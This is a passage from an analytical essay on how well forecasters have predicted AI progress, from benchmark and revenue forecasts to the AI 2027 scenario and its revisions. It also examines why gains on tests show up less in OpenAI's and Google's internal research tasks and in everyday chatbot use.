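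The apparent four-year error is based on only 15 hard problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment under FRI's article. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and companies test many models. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but this result is little help in estimating by how much.

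The panel also disagreed widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, so GPT-5.2 was no surprise to some of them, which the median doesn't show.

### Forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely did better in a survey run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Around the start of 2025, its 421 respondents made forecasts for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

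| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.7 |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

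The last column measures gains in log odds, except for RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches a strong human solution and higher scores are possible. The column averages about 1.2, so the group was slightly too pessimistic overall, though some forecasts were too optimistic.

These forecasts were a little easier than they look, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. Respondents who had seen the announcement could start from o3's scores of 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-bench Verified. Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, had entered her numbers on 13 December 2024, about a week before the announcement. She reports in Planned Obsolescence that FrontierMath was the only benchmark on which she did not overestimate progress.

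Some respondents did not extend the existing trend when forecasting Cybench scores. Others wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were good at cyberattacks, so their forecasts depended on what companies would choose to report as well as what models could do.

SWE-bench scores stopped short of the forecast, which puzzled Epoch AI. It doubted that faulty problems were the reason, but OpenAI's later audit makes that explanation more likely. The forecasters may therefore have been roughly right about the models' abilities, even though they misjudged the test.

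Respondents were much further off on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure that was several months old. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and tripling the correct total would have given $19.2 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

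Respondents who expected very powerful AI before 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others but were no more accurate. Two people can predict the same scores for next year and still disagree by decades about when AI will replace human workers, because they interpret the scores differently.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

The best-known forecast to have overshot is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In its month-by-month story, AI companies fully automate coding and then, during 2027, reach superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, assessed its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 0.65. A July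 note based on newer data raised it to about 0.75.

In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, so the actual gain was 19% of the predicted gain in percentage points. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, but in the story leading companies had reached that value by June.

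The accuracy of the time horizon forecast depends on which curve counts as the forecast. The original graph contained an error that made its curve too steep. METR's 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario. Readers saw only the steeper curve in 2025, so the public forecast was too fast even if the underlying model was not.

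The figure of 65% of the predicted pace also depends partly on how the predictions are weighted. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories before averaging. If every prediction had counted equally, the mean would have been 75% of the predicted pace and the median 84%. They think equal weighting is the worse method, but it would have made their forecasts look more accurate, so their choice is a point in favour of their honesty.

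The blog Second Thoughts objects that the figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The authors' own estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, which many would consider the central prediction, was only 17% of what they had predicted. In a comment under the article, someone who is apparently one of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue has since overtaken the scenario's forecast.

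Dividing the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 by the pace gives the number of months the story would take. At a pace of 0.65 it takes 51 months and ends in mid-2029, and at 0.75 it takes 44 months and ends in late 2028. This assumes a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to push the dates somewhat later.

The authors should also have expected an overshoot. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, another co-author, called the scenario roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Most of the team thought things would take longer. If the authors were well calibrated, actual progress should be slower than in such a scenario about four times in five.

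### The revisions since

The authors have changed their central estimates several times, and not always in the same direction.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* appears; Kokotajlo's own median for the "intelligence explosion" has moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding 3–5 years later than the old one did |
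| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates move slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the arrival of an automated coder as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the December change largely to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two methods that do not rely on time horizons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue. They admitted that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder,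 or whether any finite one does.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made their largest change less than three months later. In August Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 10 November, they say one will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A superhuman AI researcher roughly means that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

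The biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues derive a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI from the report's doubled pace and its guess that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. (If the causes multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. They now put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, yet in the February grading it was at 17% of the scenario's value. Either it rose very quickly in nine months, or nobody can measure it well enough to grade a forecast with it, or both.

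The revision relies heavily on METR's estimate being about right. At 1.3, the low end of METR's plausible range, the same conversion gives a speed-up of only 1.2. One of the methods behind the revision, whose median date is February 2027, keeps the August model but discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate, which treats a noisy measurement as nearly certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's 4% chance of such a speed-up was reasonable, and that a study like METR's would report one 60% of the time if it were real and 15% of the time if it were not. Given such a report, the chance that the speed-up is real would be about 14%.

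Lifland and colleagues would reply that the surprise discredits the old model, and they also use other methods. A straight-line extrapolation of the AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, predicts a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. But most of these methods draw on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data came from separate companies. None of the dates in the November forecast has arrived yet.

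### Judgement against trend lines

FRI compared its tournament forecasters with two very simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The group's median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

FRI explains that many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. On MATH, a forecast of no change would have been far worse than the superforecasters'. The result is good evidence for starting a forecast from a trend, but it can't show that trend lines beat people on AI benchmarks in particular.

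In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the highest ECI would be 169 and the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours. Her ECI forecast was close to a simple extrapolation of the trend, since the top score was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. A straight line from 154 to 169 puts the top score at about 164 in early September, when GPT-6 Astra reached 167.

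Her forecast for time horizons did worse. It implied 2.3 doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes by the end of the year, or a doubling about every 174 days. That is close to METR's estimate of 165 days for models since 2023 on its original tasks. METR's rate since 2024, a doubling every 109 days, would have given around 60 hours by the same date. For early September, the 165-day rate gives about 16 hours and the 109-day rate about 29. METR measured GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, but on new tasks, so the figure is only roughly comparable.

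Her two forecasts were also inconsistent. When the index was launched, each doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 5 ECI points. At that ratio, the 15-point rise she forecast would mean three doublings, or a time horizon of 39 hours, which would have been much closer to the actual result. Her time-horizon forecast was less accurate because she used an older, slower rate of progress, whereas her ECI forecast used the recent rate.

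In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviewed its writer's ten predictions about specific tasks. She had thought it 80% likely that AI would solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems got perfect scores in July. She had given a 20% chance to AI writing a publishable mathematics paper from scratch, and considers that achieved "in spirit", though AI's poor explanations leave this uncertain. She had also given a 20% chance to AI organising a 100-guest wedding, which had not happened. Overall, she thinks milestones are arriving 30–50% faster than she expected. She did much of the scoring with the help of two AI models, which disagreed about how to score a prediction involving a birthday party.

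### Which errors recur

Forecasts of language-model scores have been too low more often than too high. Generalist forecasters made the largest errors, on Hypermind in 2021 and in FRI's tournament in 2022. People who follow AI closely were nearly right about 2023 and 2025, but their forecasts have been too low for some 2026 results. The clear overestimates are *AI 2027*, Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 and two forecasts for SWE-bench.

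Many of the low forecasts relied on out-of-date information. Hypermind's users ignored methods that others had already published, the superforecasters at first did not account for Minerva, and respondents in the 2025 survey multiplied an old revenue figure. Forecasters can avoid this error without a theory of AI progress by checking the latest results before extending the trend.

Forecasters also made their ranges too narrow. Steinhardt says that most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be, and he credits practice in calibration for his own wider ranges. In 2022, he and the AI specialists gave almost the same median forecast for the 2024 MATH score (80.7% and 80%), but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. A year later, the Metaculus forecast implied a 15% chance that the score would exceed 95% and a 7% chance that it would exceed 97.5%.

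Long-range forecasts have mostly moved earlier too. Sarma and colleagues report that between two large surveys of AI researchers, one year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Well-calibrated forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If their dates keep moving earlier, they should have moved them further the first time. But in December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast later, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to calibrate on.

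### What the record leaves out

AI beat the forecasts on three of the contest's four benchmarks. People remember the forecast of 12.7% for MATH, which was too low. Few people remember that the same forecasters were too optimistic about the fourth benchmark, which tests whether systems can withstand images doctored to fool them. A list of only the famous misses would therefore wrongly suggest that AI always beats expectations.

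Including only events that happened can also bias a formal test. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models to predict when scientific advances would occur. All six predicted dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months. Every event in the test had occurred by March 2026, so a guess of 2028 could only count as too late, and the test left out advances that people expected in 2025 but that never came. Lists of broken AI records have the same bias.

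Cotra raises a related problem with her own milestones, which she chose partly because they were easy to specify. Such tasks tend to be easier for AI, so forecasters who only ask questions with clear answers will see AI succeed sooner than it does at work that is hard to define.

The forecasts are also not fully independent of one another. At least one participant in FRI's tournament cited Steinhardt's blog as a reason not to underestimate AI again. Another said he had taken part in both that tournament and the Hypermind contest, but had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result months before the public did. Lifland competed in 2021, co-wrote *AI 2027* and helped grade it. The AI Futures Project worked with Epoch AI on the review of the 2025 survey. When these forecasts agree, the forecasters may have learned from one another as well as from the data.

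A forecaster can predict a benchmark score accurately and still be wrong by a large factor about performance on other work. In the 2026 article *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. The forecaster now thinks the factor is around 20 and could be well over 100. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work, horizons seem to be a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks.

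Respondents in the 2025 survey predicted the RE-Bench score almost exactly, forecasting 1.1 when the result was 1.13. RE-Bench is meant to measure whether AI can do AI research, but Epoch AI points out that its problems are tidy, give quick feedback and rarely require several things to happen at once, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. OpenAI also raised its risk rating for biological and chemical weapons to "high" that year, which the same respondents had given only a 30% chance.

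## Whether gains on tests carry over to real work

The most detailed evidence on this question comes from AI companies' records of how their own researchers use AI. These companies have the newest models and unusually keen users, so their results may not hold for a typical office. But the records are a useful check on benchmarks because the tasks were real work and weren't designed to be easy to score.

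### The records at OpenAI and Google

In September 2026 OpenAI published success rates for tasks that its researchers gave coding agents between January and July. It counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. An AI classifier judged from the sessions whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need.

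The published rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could affect the rates a lot. Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks, the classifier cannot judge 30 of them, and the agents succeed at 46% of the other 70. The true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Vague tasks are probably harder to judge than coding tasks, so the exclusions may also make the sample more like a benchmark.

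A success in the September data could include human help. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In its update of 18 November, OpenAI reported how often agents finished tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

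These rates are easier to compare with METR's results, because METR's agents also work without help. The rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output in September, so they do not mean that AI does nearly half of OpenAI's research.

Success also varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's November report with two from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

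| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Task length may explain some of the spread, since checking on a training run probably takes less time than writing serving software.

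When success rates vary this much between types of task, a change in the mix of tasks can raise the average even if the models do not improve. Suppose researchers give agents only two types of task, monitoring and inference code, and the success rates stay at 79% and 25%. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall rate rises from 36% to 52%.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. In September the company had reported especially notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of task they succeed at most often.

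Changes in what people delegate can also hide progress. OpenAI found that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length corrects for the longer ones, but people who trust an agent more may also give it harder tasks of the same length, or vaguer instructions. A company could avoid both problems by keeping a sample of real tasks from one month and running every new model on it.

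Google released comparable data with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, and that some parts of that research are becoming automated while humans remain involved. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz welcomes the report's 217 pages but complains that he often could not tell what its scores meant.

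### Naam's case against the charts

In November, the technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's and Google's records to argue that charts based on METR's time horizons badly mislead people about AI research. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

For comparison, he estimates the same companies' 80% horizons from their ECI scores, counting about five points as one doubling. These test-based horizons are about 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as its real one, and about 6 hours for Google, 41 times as long.

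He also argues that the gap is widening for OpenAI, whose real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. He doesn't claim this about Google, whose chart covers a single period.

Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* curve overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100. This is a weaker point than the comparison with METR, because the original *AI 2027* curve was already known to be too steep.

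### How large the gap in level is

Naam's test-based figures were converted from another index, but the gap does not depend on them. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, about 12 times Naam's 16 minutes, even though that model is older than the ones OpenAI's researchers were using in October.

The bigger difficulty is that the two sources may measure task length differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. A task that METR counts as ten hours might therefore appear as one hour in a company's records.

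A full tenfold correction would shrink the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to 3.3-fold, so Naam is right to reply that it cannot remove the whole gap. The correction may not apply in full, because OpenAI describes its measure only as the estimated time a human would take and doesn't specify whether that human is an insider or a newcomer.

If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, the rate in METR's latest figures, a 33-fold gap would take about 18 months to close and a 3.3-fold gap about six. A forecaster could add that delay to the date at which a model reaches a given test score.

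Naam made another adjustment, raising OpenAI's success rates to allow for requests that can't be fulfilled. A researcher's instructions may be ambiguous, the task may be impossible, or the agent's tools may break. Without this adjustment, the 80% horizon would be shorter than 16 minutes. Naam doesn't mention a similar adjustment to the Google figure, so the two numbers are poor evidence that OpenAI's agents are better than Google's.

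### Whether the gap is widening

OpenAI's four success rates for March and October allow a rough check on the slope. To apply METR's formula, this check treats tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long, the midpoints on a log scale. The October success rates of 46% and 35% correspond to log odds of −0.16 and −0.62, so each doubling of task length lowers the log odds by 0.46.

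Extending that line in both directions gives the task lengths at which agents would succeed 50% and 80% of the time, and the same can be done for March.

| Success rate | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October 80% horizon matches Naam's estimate, though partly by luck, because he adjusted the success rates upwards and this calculation does not. On these numbers, he is right that the 80% horizon has hardly moved. But the 50% horizon on real tasks doubles every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months, though still very fast.

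The two standards give different results because agents improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones. Between March and October, the odds of success rose 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours and 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours. If the same pattern holds for tasks of a few minutes, agents barely improved at those. But the 80% horizon of 16 minutes is extrapolated from data on much longer tasks.

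It also depends heavily on how many tasks are impossible. If one task in five is impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time, and an agent that sometimes fails the other tasks has no 80% horizon. The next table repeats the calculation with different shares of impossible tasks, assuming the share is the same in both months and for both lengths.

| Impossible tasks | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time at 80% | Doubling time at 50% |
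|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 5.0 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months | 4.4 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months | 3.9 months |

Naam finds that his own adjustment leaves his conclusions mostly intact. In this simpler calculation, the gap remains large, since 44 minutes is still only a twelfth of the roughly 9 hours predicted from tests, but the slope at 80% changes substantially. At the implied pace, agents would need almost eight years to reach 9 hours if every task is possible, and less than two if a fifth are impossible. Neither number is a reliable forecast, but the difference between them shows how little seven months of data can establish about the 80% slope.

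A fifth may be too high. But at least 16% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified had faulty tests, even though people had prepared that benchmark with some care, and researchers do not check whether their everyday requests can be solved.

The unit of time could also make progress on the tests look faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that insiders are three times as fast as newcomers on one-hour tasks and ten times as fast on 40-hour tasks, because long tasks depend more on knowing the project. A rise from 1 hour to 40 hours in METR's units would then be a rise from 20 minutes to 4 hours for insiders. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 5.3 months, close to the doubling time in OpenAI's records at 50% success.

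There is strong evidence that AI performs at a lower level on real tasks than on tests, though the gap is probably smaller than 33-fold when hours are measured the same way for both. Progress also seems somewhat slower on real tasks than on tests. Naam's stronger claim, that the gap is growing rapidly, holds at a standard of 80% success and depends on assumptions that outsiders cannot check.

### More activity, and how much more progress?

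A completed task is useful to a company only if it leads to a better product or an earlier release. OpenAI's records show that agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, 11 times as much as in May. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, up from $1,500 in September, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

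The researchers also produced more. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours* (2026) reports that each active contributor ships several times as much code as before 2025. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI cautions that such counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and that it has also had much more computing power since 2025.

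OpenAI's models have improved much more slowly than agent use has grown. Since August 2025, progress has been 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, compared with 14 on the public version. This small difference may not be real, because the two versions use different benchmarks and OpenAI's models score higher on the internal one.

One reason gains on tests may not fully carry over to real work is that speeding up part of a project leaves the rest as slow as before. Suppose a project takes ten days, four for writing code and six for waiting for training runs and judging results. If agents make the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.4 days, and even instant coding would only bring it down to six.

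Computing power seems to be one of the bottlenecks in AI research. In August, new security rules cut the computing power for OpenAI's Astra-class models by 59% in a week, and experiments on other models took up about 85% of what was freed. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. When computing power is short, agents that write experiments faster can lengthen the queue without producing more results.

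It may also be too early for the index to show any speedup in research from agents. Models released by October drew on months of earlier research, much of it done before the steepest rise in agent use. If that rise has made research much faster, the effect should appear in models released in 2027.

Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI. METR judged that AI caused most of the acceleration it found at Anthropic, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

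### Three explanations of the gap

Tests may overstate what AI can do because, as Lee argues, they leave out the untidy parts of real work, such as deciding what needs doing. OpenAI's researchers consider this kind of judgement AI agents' weak point. They complained of poor "research taste" and sloppy output that needs close review before anyone builds on it.

According to Infobae, researchers who worked on the initial training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. In METR's few tests of judgement, models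 were also weak but improving.

However, OpenAI's figures show that agents did worst at writing inference code, which a program can at least partly test, and did well at communication, which is vaguer work. AI's results therefore don't depend simply on whether the work is checkable. Communication may be graded more leniently, since a passable summary counts as a success while code with one serious bug does not. Knowledge of OpenAI's own systems may also matter, and a public benchmark cannot test it because the company's code is private.

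A second possibility is that the ability is real but unreliable. In OpenAI's October data, the 50% horizon is about eight times the 80% horizon, compared with about five and a half times for GPT-5 on METR's original tasks. So agents can do fairly long jobs some of the time but still fail at short ones more often than an employer would like. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

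How much an agent's failures matter depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p at a task that takes a person T hours, and the person redoes failed tasks from scratch. Delegation then saves time on average if instructing the agent and checking its work takes less than p × T. For a three-hour task at a 46% success rate, the limit is about 83 minutes. Delegation is clearly worthwhile if instructing and checking take 15 minutes in total, even though the agent fails more often than not, but the person would be faster alone if they take two hours.

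This may explain why OpenAI's researchers value agents so highly. In a survey of 101 of them, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months. Of 28 asked, 27 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. These are opinions, and METR's trial of software developers showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. But someone who runs several agents at once and can quickly discard bad results has good reason to want them.

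If unreliability is the main obstacle, practical gains may come suddenly. Suppose an employer needs 90 minutes to instruct an AI and check its work on a task that takes a person three hours. At a 40% success rate, delegating the task loses 18 minutes on average, while at 60% it saves 18. If the success rate rose steadily, the employer would find the AI useless for months and then worth paying for.

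The remaining explanation is that organisations adapt slowly. This cannot explain much of the low success rate at OpenAI, because the figures include only tasks that researchers gave to agents. It may explain more of the difference between tasks completed and progress made, because jobs that agents cannot do take up a growing share of people's time, and teams have to reorganise around those jobs.

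At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the company's researchers had at least four agents running at once at busy times.

Few employers can change that quickly. They may lack written instructions that an agent could follow, or staff who have time to check its work. Their gains would then come later than OpenAI's, but could continue for years even if the models stopped improving.

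## What ordinary chatbot use shows and what it hides

Most people know AI through a chatbot, usually ChatGPT. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users, Adds New 'Intelligent UI'*. Someone can use it every week for a year and notice little change while frontier models' benchmark scores rise steeply. Some of the possible reasons hide how fast AI is improving, while others hide only how capable the best models are.

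### Easy questions leave little room for improvement

Under the logistic formula that links capability to scores, the same gain in capability does much less for an easy question than for a hard one. Suppose a new model is 2 units more capable than the old one:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 98.2% right | 99.8% right |
| Hard question | 12% right | 50% right |

Someone who asks each model twenty hard questions can expect two or three right answers from the old one and ten from the new one. With twenty easy questions, the old model has a 70% chance of making no mistakes and the new one a 95% chance. About two thirds of people who asked both models the easy questions would see no mistakes from either, and could reasonably conclude that nothing had changed.

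The new model makes about a seventh as many mistakes on easy questions. A user who asks ten questions a day would see a mistake every forty days instead of every six. A user who kept a record would notice the difference, but few people keep one.

People can see the difference on hard questions only if they can check the answers. A correct proof looks much like a confidently written wrong one to someone who can't follow it.

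*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. In about 49% of messages, users asked for information or advice, and in 40% they asked the chatbot to produce something, such as an email or code. Answers to the first kind scored higher in both direct user feedback and an automated measure of satisfaction. So nearly half of the messages were of a kind ChatGPT already handled relatively well, although not all of them were easy.

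Models also still get some simple questions wrong. On 24 November 2026, Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced a benchmark of 544 elementary prompts, one of which asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark tests whether a model answers such questions, and slight variations of them, correctly every time, which makes small gains in reliability visible. If passing required twenty correct variations, the old model in the example would pass 70% of the time and the new one 95%. Google says frontier models made significant progress on the benchmark in six months, but a person who asked each question once could easily have missed it.

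### Free and older models

Few users pay for AI. In *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, Eadicicco cites a June 2025 estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that 3% of AI users were paid subscribers. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported in July 2026 that more than 50 million of ChatGPT's over 900 million weekly users paid, or roughly one in eighteen.

For a long time, most people also had no experience of reasoning models. Just after GPT-5 launched in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025). If 5% of all users paid and they all behaved like Plus subscribers, at most about 1.3% of users used reasoning models each day before the launch, and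 about 8% just afterwards.

Reasoning models had been available for months by then, and they account for much of the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024. To use one earlier, most users had to pay or select it from a menu.

But if free users always get models that are a year old, they still see the same rate of progress as everyone else, one year late. Progress looks slower only when the delay grows. If the delay grows from three months to nine over a year, users see only six months of progress in that year. Someone whose model never changes sees no progress, because the delay grows by a month every month.

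Some ChatGPT users were in that position without knowing it. In April 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a GPT-4o-era model with a stated knowledge cutoff of April 2024. He thought this would surprise many people, who would expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest. People who judged AI by ChatGPT's voice mode that spring were judging technology about two years old.

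Free users now get new models sooner. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT enables unlimited chats on free accounts and upgrades to newer models* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI moved free accounts to GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, and added a button that makes the model reason for longer. In October free users got GPT-6 Luna, a month after the first GPT-6 models reached paying customers, while paying users got the larger GPT-6 Sol.

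The models now differ more in size than in age, and the difference can be large. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on the same 100 everyday errands, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. GPT-6 Luna succeeded in 18.8% of its attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer version of the paid model, in 61.4%, and GPT-6 Astra in 62.5%.

Astra leads Luna by 2.0 units in log odds, the same gap as between the two models in the invented example. A gap of that size is obvious on tasks that involve many files but nearly invisible on easy questions.

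This may reconcile the views of two computer scientists whom Eadicicco interviewed in February 2026. Oren Etzioni compared free AI to an eager but inexperienced intern and paid AI to a seasoned one. James Landay saw no big difference between them, partly because companies keep moving advanced features into their free versions. Landay could be right about ordinary conversation and Etzioni about longer work.

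### Gains in programming and mathematics

The fastest measured gains have come in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML, a test that developers don't seem to have trained for.

Chatterji and colleagues found that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming. The largest category was "practical guidance", such as tutoring, how-to advice and help with ideas. Looking up information came close behind, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports that it grew from 14% to 24% of conversations in a year. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work.

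Axios gives a different ranking for the United States, where nearly half of adults use AI chatbots, most commonly to search for basic information. The rankings may differ because OpenAI's researchers counted a request for a recipe as looking something up, but a request for a personal training plan as practical guidance. Programming is a minor use in both.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that practical guidance, writing and looking up information were still the most common uses a year later, although work with images and other media was growing fastest and had reached 7.8% of messages.

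Suppose that every programming request is as hard as the hard question above and every other request is as easy as the easy one. If 4.2% of a person's requests are about programming, the new model raises their overall success rate from 94.6% to 97.7%. If a third are, the rate rises from 70% to 83%, which is more than four times the improvement.

Usage data from ChatGPT probably understate how much people program with AI. OpenAI excludes business accounts and its coding agent, Codex, from these statistics and acknowledges that they underrepresent technical use. Chatterji and colleagues also cite a study in which a third of work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude were about programming. The exclusions also suggest that some of the most impressive uses now happen outside the chat window, where most users never see them.

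### The reception of GPT-5

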